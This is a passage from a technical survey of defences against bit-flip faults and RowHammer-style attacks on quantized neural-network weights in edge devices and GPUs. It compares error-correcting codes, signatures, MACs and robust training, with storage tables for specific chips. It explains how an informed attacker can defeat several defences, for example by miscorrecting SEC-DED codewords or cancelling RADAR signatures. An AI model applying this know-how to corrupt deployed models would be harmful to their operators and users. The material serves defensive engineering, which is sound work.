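Protecting 1% of the weights reportedly stops the attack on every model tested, but MobileNetV2 still loses 44.3% of its accuracy. Compact networks are harder to protect, possibly because they spread the computation over fewer weights.

Rahaman and Bhunia had to protect 20% of a ResNet-18, but against 25 chosen flips instead of at most ten. Listing the protected positions also takes storage. If the protected weights are a randomly scattered 1% of ResNet-18's weights, even a well-compressed list of their positions takes about 118 KB, or 1% of the size of all the weights.

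### Several errors in one codeword

An attacker can aim several flips at one codeword, and SEC-DED guarantees nothing beyond two errors.

In the 12-position code described earlier, checks 8 and 4 cover the sign bit in position 12. An attacker can flip the sign bit of the weight 5 along with checks 8 and 4. All four checks then pass, but the total number of 1s is odd, so the decoder treats the overall parity bit as the only error, corrects it and returns −123. If the attacker flips the overall parity bit too, the decoder receives a valid codeword and reports no error.

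In the standard code for 64 data bits, the closest codewords differ in four bits, so an attacker can flip three of the four and the decoder will flip the fourth, producing the wrong codeword. An attacker can work out these patterns in advance. If the device halts or restarts on an uncorrectable error, an attacker who only wants to stop it needs just two flips.

Encoding each weight as a longer codeword has a similar limit. Galil and colleagues defeated DeepNcode by finding the nearest valid codeword that decodes to a weight of the opposite sign. They also point out that weight scaling doesn't help against sign flips in floating-point weights, because dividing −*cw* by *c* still gives −*w*.

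Error-correcting codes do not protect against an attacker who has taken over the operating system or the firmware. The attacker can change the weights with ordinary writes, and the memory controller will compute correct check bits for the new values.

### Deliberate flips with correction switched on

RowHammer can flip only some cells, often in only one direction, so getting three useful flips into one codeword is difficult. Recent attacks on computers show that this difficulty is not reliable protection.

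DDR5 and LPDDR4 memory chips correct single errors internally, using on-die ECC. *Phoenix*, a RowHammer study from ETH Zürich's Computer Security Group, reports bit flips on all 15 DDR5 devices tested. The group concluded that "on-die ECC does not stop RowHammer", according to The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack* (2025). Many edge devices use LPDDR4, and in some of these chips with internal correction, the weakest cells flip after only 4,800 activations of a neighbouring row.

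The evidence on stronger correction comes from graphics cards. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced the first RowHammer flips in GPU memory and used them to damage another user's neural networks, which had been 80% accurate. Switching on error correction stopped that attack. In 2026 the same team presented an attack that gets past error correction, as described in The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. The researchers say the cards can't be fixed without new hardware.

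TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* reports that the attack caused 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards with error correction off. If 377,000 flips fell independently into 64-bit words, more than 500 words per gigabyte would contain two flips, and about one word in every two gigabytes would contain three. With correction on, the researchers saw double errors and two triple errors that the hardware corrected to the wrong values. One card had to reset every two hours, which stopped every program running on it.

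The two miscorrections on these cards show that error correction can fail in real hardware as the theory predicts. But the cards are not edge devices, and two miscorrections are far from a controlled attack on chosen weights. A microcontroller that reads its weights from internal flash or SRAM isn't exposed to RowHammer, so an attacker would need another method, such as tampering with the supply voltage or the firmware.

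### RADAR against an informed attacker

RADAR stores a two-bit signature, taken from a masked sum, for each group of weights. Li and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows this but doesn't know the secret key or the interleaving pattern. They tested such an attack on ResNet-20, adding ten flips to the ten damaging ones. Each added flip is meant to fall in the same group as a damaging one and move the sum the other way, so that the signature stays the same.

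Detection and accuracy after zeroing both dropped sharply without interleaving. Interleaving kept detection close to its level for the ordinary attack, because it usually put the paired weights in different groups.

The key alone is a weak defence here. Opposite flips cancel whenever the two weights have the same key bit, which happens about half the time. An attacker who guesses has about a one in a thousand chance of hiding all ten pairs, but doesn't need all ten, since five ordinary flips reduced ResNet-20's accuracy from 90% to 41%.

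For large groups the key helps even less. It has only 16 bits, so in a group of 512 weights the bits presumably repeat, with 32 weights sharing each one. An attacker who worked out the grouping could make opposite flips in two of these 32 weights, and the flips would cancel even if the attacker didn't know the key. Security then depends mainly on the interleaving pattern. The experiments used a fixed rule for it, but a real device should keep the interleaving distance secret in on-chip SRAM and vary it between layers, as Li and colleagues suggest.

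An attacker can also avoid the sign bits and flip bit 6, which changes a weight by 64 steps. Matching the damage of ten sign-bit flips in ResNet-20 took about 30 of these. The two-bit signature detects only about half of them, so Li and colleagues propose a third signature bit,

S_C = floor(M/64) mod 2,

where *M* is the masked sum. A flip in bit 6 moves *M* by exactly 64, so S_C catches any odd number of them in a group. The signatures grow by half, from 8.2 to 12.3 KB for ResNet-20 and from 5.6 to 8.4 KB for ResNet-18. The attacker could still move down to bit 5, where the longer signature again misses about half of the flips, but would need more flips to do the same damage.

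### How SANAI spreads out an attack

Even a strong code fails, as SEC-DED does, if an attacker can put enough errors into one codeword. *SANAI*, which hides its check bits in other layers, addresses this by using a secret key to choose which weights share a codeword. The table compares this keyed grouping with grouping adjacent weights in a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. Both cases have the same flipped bits and use a code that corrects four errors in every 24 weights.

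| Flips | Grouping | Codewords with more than four errors | Most errors in one codeword | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Adjacent | 3 | 12 | 66.0% |
| 100 | Keyed | 0 | 2 | 95.1% |
| 500 | Adjacent | 22 | 14 | 10.1% |
| 500 | Keyed | 0 | 3 | 94.9% |

Keyed grouping needs no extra check bits. Sensitive weights tend to lie close together, and the key defeats the attack by scattering them. *SANAI* also reports 10.1% accuracy for this network without protection, so 22 failed codewords apparently did as much harm as all 500 flips.

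The shuffling happens within each layer, so it works less well in small layers. A first layer with 1,728 weights fills 72 codewords. If 100 flips landed there, about one codeword on average would get more than four errors, even with perfect shuffling.

Protection also fails if the attack flips bits in weights that the code doesn't cover. In a ResNet-18 for ImageNet, keyed grouping let the decoder correct every codeword, but accuracy after 500 flips was only 1.5% because the code covered 10% of the weights and some of the flips landed in the other 90%. Across the networks tested, between 76% and 100% of the flips hit protected weights. At 76%, 120 of the 500 flips would remain uncorrected, and 10 are enough to ruin this network. An informed attacker would avoid the protected weights, which this attack did not try to do.

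The code did better against attacks meant to make a network mistake one particular class for another. These attacks mostly flipped bits in the last layer, which the code protected, and their average success rate on a ResNet-50 for ImageNet fell from about 98% to 8%.

For language models, *SANAI* uses a stronger code that covers 12 weights per codeword and corrects up to 12 errors. An attacker who flips only sign bits can cause at most 12 errors in a codeword, one per weight, so the decoder corrects all of these flips in the protected layers. The table gives accuracy on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%.

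| Model | Flips | Without protection | With *SANAI* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | 26 | 23.8% | 45.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1,308 | 28.4% | 31.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 500 | 25.0% | 79.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 10 | 27.0% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1,174,405 | 23.6% | 71.0% |

The decoder restored the original weights exactly in every case. A subtler attack, which keeps the model's text fluent while making its answers wrong, reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 70% to 37% with 160 bit flips. *SANAI* restored this model too.

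These results depend on protecting the right layers. Ranking layers by the size of their weights missed the small layers that the attacks hit, and the model collapsed as if it had no protection. Ranking by gradients fixed this. The guarantee also has no margin, because 12 flipped sign bits use up the code's full capacity. One more wrong bit, even among the check bits stored in other layers, would make the codeword uncorrectable.

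An attacker who knows the code can reach 13 errors by flipping a second bit in one of the 12 weights. On Qwen2-0.5B with adjacent grouping, matching the damage of 26 flips on the unprotected model took about 600 errors, 23 times as many. At the 0.31 RowHammer flips per second that Velčický and colleagues assume, the attack would take 32 minutes instead of 84 seconds. A device that rewrote corrected weights every few minutes could stop it.

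With keyed grouping, the decoder repaired every attack of up to 1,300 errors when the attacker did not have the key. An attacker who has the key can break codewords again. In that case, 650 errors raised perplexity from about 18 to 1,170, compared with 37,635 for adjacent grouping. The model is useless at either level, so the defence depends on keeping the key secret.

### Training against chosen flips

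Stutz and colleagues extended their training method from random to adversarial bit errors. It minimizes the expected value of

max L(f(x; w̃), y),

where the maximum is over all damaged copies w̃ of the weights with up to ε flipped bits, at most one per weight. At each training step, the software searches for a damaging set of flips and trains the network on the result.

The table gives test errors for 8-bit networks on CIFAR-10, where random guessing has a 90% error. Each figure is the highest error from 80 attacks by an opponent with full access to the network.

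| Training | No flips | 160 flips | 320 flips | 480 flips | 640 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust quantization only | 4.9% | 91.2% | 91.2% | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| Weight clipping | 5.3% | 20.5% | 60.8% | 79.1% | 83.9% |
| Clipping and random errors | 5.4% | 14.7% | 33.9% | 54.2% | 80.4% |
| Clipping and adversarial errors | 5.5% | 15.2% | 26.2% | 55.1% | 77.4% |

Training with random errors protects a network against deliberate bit flips almost as well as training with adversarial errors. Random training exposes the network to about 880,000 wrong bits at once, 110,000 of them sign bits, so the network learns not to depend heavily on any one weight. A manufacturer that trains a network for undervolted memory therefore also gets some security, without extra storage.

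But the protection is only partial, and after 160 flips the test error was still about three times as high as without flips. On TinyImageNet, even the adversarially trained network's error rose from 38% to 53% after 80 flips and to 98% after 240. On handwritten digits, the error after 160 flips was 70% with random training and 19% with the best adversarial training.

Results like these also depend on the attack used to measure them. With 320 flips, the older standard attack raised the clipped network's error to only 25%, while Stutz and colleagues' attack raised it to 61%. They also describe an earlier defence based on one-bit weights that seemed to withstand 541 flips, until a better attack broke it with 35. A measured tolerance is therefore an upper estimate that a stronger attack may lower.

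### Message authentication codes

A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag computed from the data and a secret key. Without the key, an attacker can't work out the right tag for changed data or find a change that leaves the tag the same, and so can do no better than guess. With a well-designed MAC and a *t*-bit tag, a changed block passes the check with probability 2^-t, whichever bits the attacker flips.

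An ordinary checksum can miss bit flips that an attacker chooses. The CRCs that Li and colleagues compared with RADAR detect any one or two flips, but certain patterns of three flips leave the remainder unchanged whatever the weights are. Anyone who knows the division rule, which is public, can find these patterns.

The storage overhead depends on tag length and the number of weights per tag. The table is for the 1.73 MB MCUNet classifier with one tag per 512 weights. The last column gives the average time until an attack succeeds if the attacker tries once per second and the device restores the weights after each failed attempt.

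| Tag length | Storage | Chance that a change passes | Average time to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 3.4 KB | 1 in 256 | 4 minutes |
| 16 bits | 6.8 KB | 1 in 65,536 | 18 hours |
| 32 bits | 13.5 KB | 1 in 4.3 billion | 136 years |
| 64 bits | 27 KB | 1 in 1.8 × 10^19 | 580 billion years |

The 64-bit tags take up 1.6% as much storage as the weights. One tag for every 64 weights would raise this to 12.5%, the same as SEC-DED, while a single tag for the whole network takes eight bytes. Unlike RADAR's signatures, MAC tags can be stored in the same DRAM as the weights, because an attacker who changes a tag only triggers an alarm. Only the key, typically 16 bytes, has to stay secret on the chip. The tag calculation should also include each block's address, so that an attacker can't swap two valid blocks undetected.

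Memory that already has check bits can hold the tags without extra storage. *HashTag* (Lamster, Unterguggenberger and colleagues, 2023; unrelated to the HASHTAG signatures) proposes replacing SEC-DED with short hashes and parity bits. Standard server memory has 64 check bits for every 512 data bits. The design frees 16 of the 64 while detecting and correcting errors better than the standard code, or up to 51 if it only has to correct single flips. The paper proposes using the freed bits for other security features, and its fault model covers hardware failures rather than attackers, but a MAC could use the same space.

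A single SEC-DED code over the whole 512-bit block and its tag needs 11 check bits, which leaves 53 bits for the tag. The decoder first corrects any single flip, and the MAC then tests the result. If an attacker's flips cause a miscorrection, the MAC will miss it in only one case in 9 × 10^15. Correction is weaker, however, because the memory can repair only one flip in 512 data bits instead of one in every 64. At low error rates, uncorrectable random double errors would be about eight times as frequent.

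A MAC only detects changes, so the device still has to reload or zero the damaged block. It also has to check the weights each time it loads them, because a check at start-up misses later flips, and Li and colleagues cite an attack that evades periodic checks by striking between them. In their simulation, the simpler CRC added 27% to ResNet-20's inference time, so a MAC calculated in software would probably add at least as much. A chip with a built-in cipher circuit could calculate the MAC much faster.

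## What fits in the memory of a real device

Chipmakers have already made part of the choice. Many chips come with SEC-DED in some of their memories, and a designer who buys the chip can't add it to the others. The table compares three current products: an ordinary low-power microcontroller, a microcontroller with a neural accelerator, and a larger chip that pairs an accelerator with several megabytes of SRAM. (In this comparison, 1 KB is 1,024 bytes.)

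| | STM32U585 | MAX78000 | STM32N657 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM | 786 KB, shared | 442,368 INT8 weights; 512 KB for activations; 128 KB for the processor | 4.2 MB, shared |
| Flash on the chip | 2 MB | 512 KB | none |
| Memory with SEC-DED | all flash, up to 322 KB of SRAM | up to 32 KB of the processor's SRAM | at least 192 KB of SRAM |

### Which memories are protected

On the STM32U585, the flash controller adds nine check bits to every 128 data bits, and software can't turn this off, according to STMicroelectronics' *How to use error correction code (ECC) management for internal memories protection* (2026). In SRAM, the protection is optional and uses seven check bits for every 32 data bits. According to the chip manual's chapter *RAM configuration controller (RAMCFG)*, turning it on for the largest SRAM block, which has 512 KB, protects the first 256 KB, leaves the next 192 KB unprotected,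 and makes the last 64 KB unavailable because they hold the check bits. This storage amounts to one byte for every protected four-byte word, although the code needs only seven bits. Protecting a separate 64 KB block doesn't reduce usable memory, so its check bits must have their own cells.

The amount of protected memory can differ a lot even between closely related chips, so a designer has to check the exact part number. STMicroelectronics protects all the SRAM in some of its STM32H7 microcontrollers, but only the caches and a small fast memory next to the processor in others. In the newer STM32C5 series, SEC-DED covers a single SRAM block of 32 to 128 KB, depending on the model, according to an STMicroelectronics tutorial. Microchip's *ECC Protection* describes a device with SEC-DED on all its memories.

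Analog Devices offers SEC-DED for 32 KB of the MAX78000's processor SRAM, but its description of the chip's memories lists none for the flash or the accelerator's weight memory, where protection matters most. The accelerator's SRAM self-test can find stuck cells but can't correct a weight. Analog Devices also lists SEC-DED as an option for SRAM on the larger MAX78002, which holds two million INT8 weights.

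It is unclear whether the STM32N657 corrects errors in the memory that holds weights. STMicroelectronics' *STM32N647xx STM32N657xx* (2024) mentions error correction in its feature list only for 192 KB of fast memory next to the processor, but a later section lists single-error correction as a feature of the SRAM blocks in general. If that includes the blocks that hold weights, a network stored on this chip needs no further protection against isolated bit flips. A designer should confirm this before choosing a protection scheme.

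All three chips can protect at least 32 KB of SRAM, which is enough for most sets of signatures but far too little for most networks. Signatures, keys and the 32-bit biases that the processor uses should go there.

The SRAM controller's built-in error correction fixes the word it sends to the processor but leaves the wrong bit in memory, so STMicroelectronics advises developers to have their software write the corrected word back. Otherwise, a second flip in the same word can make the error uncorrectable. Weights are particularly at risk because they stay in memory for a long time.

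### The schemes side by side

ResNet-20 has 268,336 weights, which take up 262 KB in INT8. The table shows how much storage each scheme would add and what share of each chip's SRAM that would take up. For the MAX78000, the share is of the processor's 128 KB, because the accelerator does not use check bits in its own memory.

| Scheme | Bytes added | Share of weights | STM32U585 | MAX78000 | STM32N657 | What it detects or corrects |
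|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-DED, 8 weights per codeword | 32.8 KB | 12.5% | 4.2% | 26% | 0.8% | Corrects one flip per codeword, detects two |
| CRC, groups of 8 | 28.7 KB* | 10.9% | 3.7% | 22% | 0.7% | Detects any one or two flips per group |
| CRC, groups of 512 | 0.8 KB | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.02% | Detects any one or two flips per group |
| RADAR, groups of 8 | 8.2 KB* | 3.1% | 1.0% | 6.4% | 0.2% | Detects an odd number of sign-bit flips per group, and some others |
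| RADAR, groups of 32 | 2.0 KB | 0.8% | 0.3% | 1.6% | 0.05% | The same, in larger groups |
| SEC-DED inside the weights | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Corrects one flip per 64 bits, detects two |
| Error-tolerant training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Detects and corrects nothing, but limits the damage |

All these storage figures are calculated. Li and colleagues published the ones with an asterisk, and the others use the same formulas.

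A device that reloads damaged groups from flash can use groups of 512 (third row). A CRC then takes a tenth of the storage that RADAR needs with groups of eight, and it catches flips in every bit position.

The CRC was much slower than RADAR in the simulation by Li and colleagues, but their processor had to calculate it in software. The MAX78000 and the STM32N657 both have a hardware CRC unit, which should remove much of the speed difference.

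ResNet-18 has about 11.68 million weights, or 11.1 MB. The last column gives measured results where there are any.

| Scheme | Bytes added | Share of weights | STM32U585 | STM32N657 | Measured on ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-DED | 1,426 KB | 12.5% | 181% | 33% | 2.8% accuracy drop at a BER of 10^-3 |
| CRC, groups of 512 | 36.4 KB* | 0.3% | 4.6% | 0.8% | 317 ms added per inference (simulated) |
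| RADAR, groups of 128 | 22.3 KB | 0.2% | 2.8% | 0.5% | 66.3% accuracy after ten chosen flips |
| RADAR, groups of 512 | 5.6 KB* | 0.05% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 60.7% accuracy after ten chosen flips |
| SEC-DED inside the weights | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0% accuracy drop at a BER of 10^-3 |
| Error-tolerant training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

We can't use these measurements to rank the schemes because they come from different experiments. The accuracy drops under SEC-DED come from random errors, while the accuracies under RADAR come from a deliberate attack on a network that started at 69.8% accuracy.

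The MAX78000 is missing from this table because it can't run ResNet-18. Its weight memory holds only about 3.5 million weights, even at one bit each. The STM32U585 could read the weights from external memory, but the first layer alone produces 802,816 activations, which would fill 99.7% of its SRAM.

SEC-DED's storage overhead is less of a problem than the percentages suggest. Its check bits can stay in external memory next to the weights, where 1.4 MB is a small amount, while signatures have to stay on the chip.

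### When all the weights fit on the chip

On the STM32U585, ResNet-20 fits easily in the flash, and the processor can read the weights from there. SEC-DED already covers them, and the price of the chip includes the check bits. Adding signatures or hiding more check bits in the weights would do little against random errors.

A developer might copy the weights into SRAM for speed. ResNet-20 is 6 KB too large for the 256 KB that the largest block can protect, but the protected 64 KB block comes directly before that one in the address space, so the weights can span both. Together the two blocks provide 320 KB of protected memory, which leaves 58 KB for other data. The activations can go in the remaining 400 KB, since errors in them don't last.

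The MAX78000 has to copy the weights from flash into the accelerator before it can run a network. ResNet-20 would fill 61% of the weight memory, which apparently has no error correction. Mubarik and colleagues assume an error rate of 1,000 FIT per megabit for SRAM. At that rate, one device would have a bit flip in these weights every 53 years on average, and a million devices would have about 50 a day in total.

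The easiest remedy for soft errors is to reload the weights from flash every night, which needs no extra SRAM. Even at ten clock cycles per 32-bit word, reloading takes about 7 milliseconds at 100 MHz. The device should also check the flash copy before using it, and 0.8 KB of CRCs is enough for that.

Flash can become the tighter limit on this chip. A network that fills the weight memory takes up 432 of the 512 KB of flash, leaving 80 KB for the program. SEC-DED check bits for the stored copy would take 54 of those 80 KB. CRCs over groups of 512 weights would take 1.4 KB, but they can't correct an error, so the device would have to download a new copy if it found one.

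### When weights stream from external memory

ResNet-18 is nearly three times as large as the SRAM of the STM32N657, so most of its weights have to come from external memory during every inference. The chip's widest serial memory interface has 16 data lines and runs at up to 200 MHz. With one transfer per clock cycle, it delivers 400 MB per second, so reading all the weights takes 29 milliseconds. (Memory that transfers data twice per cycle would halve this.)

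The calculation could be much faster. ResNet-18 needs about 1.8 billion multiplications per image, and the accelerator can do 288 per cycle at 1 GHz, so they would take at least about 6 milliseconds. Inference speed would therefore depend mainly on how fast the weights arrive.

Under these conditions, every added byte of traffic makes inference slower. SEC-DED check bits stored next to the weights add 3.7 milliseconds per inference, or 12.5%. Signatures stored on the chip and check bits hidden inside the weights add no traffic. *SANAI*, which hides its check bits in the low-order bits of weights, makes a similar comparison for its hardware checker, using a slightly different code. Storing the check bits separately would make the model 10.9% larger, and hiding them reduces the number of bits fetched by 9.9% relative to separate storage.

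RADAR also needs working memory beyond its 5.6 KB of signatures. It forms each group from weights that lie *G* positions apart. With *G* = 512, a group of 512 weights is spread over 512 × 512 = 262,144 weights, and the device has to read nearly all of them before it can finish checking any group. To check every weight before using it, the device needs a buffer of about 256 KB, which is 6% of the STM32N657's SRAM and 46 times the size of the signatures. A shorter distance would shrink the buffer but put neighbouring weights back into the same group.

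The accelerator also fetches its weights directly, through its own cache, so they never pass through the processor. To check a signature in software, the processor would first have to copy the weights into SRAM, and the accelerator would have to read them from there. Li and colleagues avoided this problem because the processor in their simulation did the whole calculation.

The STM32N657 can decompress weights as they arrive, which reduces traffic because most INT8 weights are small and therefore contain redundant bits. In-place SEC-DED replaces those bits with check bits, which look random and don't compress. One flip in a compressed file can also damage many weights when the device unpacks it, before the decoder can correct the error. Protection should therefore cover the compressed file itself. SEC-DED and CRCs can do this because they work on any data, but RADAR and in-place check bits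 can't, because they rely on what the bits of an INT8 weight mean.

### When check bits push a model off the chip

Extra storage is most expensive when a network only just fits. If a scheme adds a share *r* to the weights, the protected network fits only if the weights take up at most

1 / (1 + r)

of the available memory. This limit is 88.9% for standard SEC-DED, 97.0% for RADAR with groups of eight, and 99.95% for RADAR with groups of 512.

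Suppose activations and software take up 1 MB of the 4.2 MB on the STM32N657, and the other 3.2 MB of SRAM has no built-in correction. A network with 3 million INT8 weights fits in that space without protection. With SEC-DED it needs 3.375 MB, which is 0.175 MB too much.

The extra energy depends on how much moves to external memory. The figures below use Mark Horowitz's 2014 estimates for a 45-nanometre process, in which reading 64 bits takes about 100 picojoules from a 1 MB SRAM and 1,300 to 2,600 from external DRAM. They are only a rough guide because they were not measured on this chip.

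| Moved to external memory | Read per inference | Time at 400 MB/s | Energy for these reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the excess | 0.175 MB | 0.4 ms | 0.03–0.06 mJ |
| One layer of 1 MB | 1 MB | 2.5 ms | 0.16–0.33 mJ |
| Everything | 3.375 MB | 8.4 ms | 0.55–1.1 mJ |

Reading the unprotected network from SRAM takes about 0.04 millijoules. If everything moves out of SRAM, reading the weights takes 15 to 30 times as much energy. At 30 images per second, these reads add roughly 15 to 32 milliwatts and keep the memory interface busy for a quarter of the time. Some of the reading can happen during calculation, which reduces the delay.

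The middle row is the most realistic. Compilers usually place whole layers in memory, as Google's Edge TPU compiler does, so if a network is even a few kilobytes too large, a whole layer can be left out. The largest layers of ResNet-18 have 2.36 million weights each.

A designer who notices this problem can easily avoid it. SEC-DED with 32 weights per codeword needs only 0.117 MB, so the network stays on the chip. RADAR with groups of eight needs 0.094 MB. A designer who can control the codeword length should try a longer codeword before giving up correction.

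The MAX78000's accelerator can't stream weights, so all of a network's weights must fit in its weight memory. If a future version kept standard SEC-DED check bits in the same memory, the largest INT8 network it could hold would shrink from 442,368 to 393,216 weights.

### What zero storage costs instead

The rows with zeros in the comparison have other costs.

| Scheme | Before deployment | On the device | Main limit |
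|---|---|---|---|
| In-place SEC-DED | A few thousand training steps to 20 passes through the data | A decoder on every read | Seven weights in every eight must be small |
| *SANAI* | Layer tests; no retraining | Extracting and decoding hidden check bits | At most about 48% of the weights with clean carriers |
| Error-tolerant training | Two to three times the training time | Nothing | Neither detects nor repairs errors |

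The decoder is the biggest obstacle on existing chips. An accelerator without one would misread in-place codewords, and a buyer can't add the wiring that Guan and colleagues propose. On the MAX78000, in-place SEC-DED could protect the copy of the weights in flash, and the processor could decode them while loading them into the accelerator, but they would be unprotected once there.

A microcontroller that runs the network in software can decode one filter at a time into a small buffer. In the widest layers of ResNet-20, a filter has 576 weights, and the processor can decode it once and then use it for multiplications at 64 positions in the image. But on the STM32U585, the flash controller already does the decoding.

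*SANAI* avoids misread weights because its hidden bits change only the low-order part of each carrier weight. An accelerator without a decoder could still run the network, with slightly altered weights. But a circuit to correct errors would have needed an extra 140 KB of working memory as a buffer for the small test network, which is more than all the processor's SRAM on the MAX78000.

Preparation is quick by comparison. *SANAI* protected the largest image classifier in a few minutes on a workstation with four graphics cards. In two networks, the hidden bits stayed intact through ten passes of further training at low learning rates, so a small update doesn't necessarily require embedding them again. At the highest learning rate tested, 0.003% to 0.004% of the bits changed.

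Another method without check bits is to run the most sensitive layers on the more reliable of two accelerators. Debnath and colleagues report that this raised accuracy under faults by an average of 9.81 percentage points in five image classifiers. Inference took 2.38% longer and used 3.34% more energy. None of the three chips in the comparison has two different accelerators.

### Check bits or a better network

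A designer could also use the extra 12.5% of storage for a larger network. Guan and colleagues list the size and INT8 accuracy of nine ImageNet classifiers, including four ResNets. The last column divides the accuracy gain between two networks evenly over equal percentage increases in size.

| Step | Weights (millions) | INT8 accuracy | Gain for 12.5% more weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 to ResNet-34 | 11.7 to 21.8 | 69.07% to 72.83% | 0.7 points |
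| ResNet-34 to ResNet-50 | 21.8 to 25.5 | 72.83% to 75.33% | 1.9 points |
| ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 | 25.5 to 60.1 | 75.33% to 77.79% | 0.3 points |

The middle step gains the most because ResNet-50 also uses a more efficient kind of layer. A network's design can matter far more than its size. SqueezeNet reaches 57.0% accuracy with 1.2 million weights, while AlexNet reaches 55.8% with 61.1 million.

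For a network like ResNet-18, 12.5% more weights should raise accuracy by about 0.7 percentage points. The benefit of SEC-DED depends on the bit error rate. In tests by Guan and colleagues, unprotected ResNet-18 lost about 0.35% accuracy at a bit error rate of 10^-5 and 4.35% at 10^-4, and SEC-DED prevented almost all of this loss. SEC-DED and the extra weights therefore give about the same benefit at a bit error rate of roughly 2 × 10^-5.

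Soft errors at 1,000 FIT per megabit would take more than 2,000 years to reach that rate. On a device that runs at full voltage, a larger network is a better use of memory than check bits, judged by average accuracy alone. Check bits are much more useful in undervolted or seriously worn memory, unless errors are so frequent that SEC-DED fails too.

A larger network may also tolerate errors better. At a BER of 10^-4, Guan and colleagues measured a loss of 1.35% for VGG16, which has 138 million weights, compared with 9.39% for SqueezeNet. But three quite different networks aren't enough to separate the effect of size from that of design. A larger network also uses more energy per inference because it does more multiplications.

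Average accuracy leaves out much of the benefit of check bits. They detect faults, which a safety standard may require, and they catch the rare flip in a 32-bit bias that ruins one device's accuracy. Abumandour stores extra copies of only those biases and similar parameters, which takes much less memory than check bits.

Higher precision is a poor use of the extra memory. A 12.5% increase in storage would allow a ninth bit in every weight. Moving from INT8 to 32-bit floating point, which quadruples the storage, raised accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points on average in the nine classifiers and by 0.69 points in ResNet-18. A ninth bit can hardly add more than that, and few chips could use it.

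### What changes with 4-bit weights

Halving the width of the weights shrinks ResNet-20 to 131 KB and ResNet-18 to 5.6 MB. The protection doesn't always shrink with them.

| Scheme, for ResNet-20 | Bytes added, INT8 | Bytes added, 4-bit | Share of weights, INT8 | Share of weights, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-DED, 64 data bits | 32.8 KB | 16.4 KB | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| CRC, groups of 8 | 28.7 KB | 24.6 KB | 10.9% | 18.8% |
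| CRC, groups of 512 | 0.8 KB | 0.8 KB | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| RADAR, groups of 8 | 8.2 KB | 8.2 KB | 3.1% | 6.3% |
| SEC-DED inside the weights | 0 | 0, if it fits | 0 | 0 |
| Error-tolerant training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

SEC-DED still takes up the same share of storage because its overhead depends on the number of bits protected, not the number of weights. Each codeword now covers 16 weights, so a double error puts twice as many weights in doubt.

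The CRC needs six bits for a group of eight 4-bit weights (32 data bits) and seven for a group of eight INT8 weights (64 data bits). Its storage overhead is therefore proportionally higher for 4-bit weights, but using larger groups avoids this increase.

RADAR's signature has two bits per group, whatever the width of the weights. For 4-bit weights, its formula would have to change, because flipping a sign bit moves the masked sum *M* by 8 instead of 128. The signature would use floor(*M*/16) and floor(*M*/8). It would detect more random errors, about 47% of single flips instead of 25%, because one bit in four would be a sign bit. Li and colleagues tested only INT8, so how well zeroing works with 4-bit weights is unknown.

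Methods that store check bits inside the weights are hardest to use when the weights have only 4 bits. These weights leave no room for the check bits *SANAI* uses, and fewer of them have the redundant bit that in-place SEC-DED needs.

Error-tolerant training has the best published results for 4-bit weights. At a bit error rate of 1%, the classifier that Stutz and colleagues trained was only 0.3 percentage points less accurate with 4-bit weights than with 8-bit ones.

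Narrower weights also free far more memory than any of these schemes takes up. If the accuracy holds up at 4 bits, a 4-bit network with SEC-DED uses 44% less memory than the same network in unprotected INT8. ResNet-18 with 4-bit weights and SEC-DED would take 6.3 MB, so it would fit in 8 MB of SRAM, which can't hold the unprotected INT8 version.

The MAX78000 accepts 4-bit weights, and three 4-bit copies of ResNet-20 would take up 402,504 of the 442,368 bytes in its weight memory. The device could run each copy and use the answer that at least two of them give. It would then need no decoder to tolerate any damage to the weights of one copy, but each decision would take three times as long and use about three times the energy.
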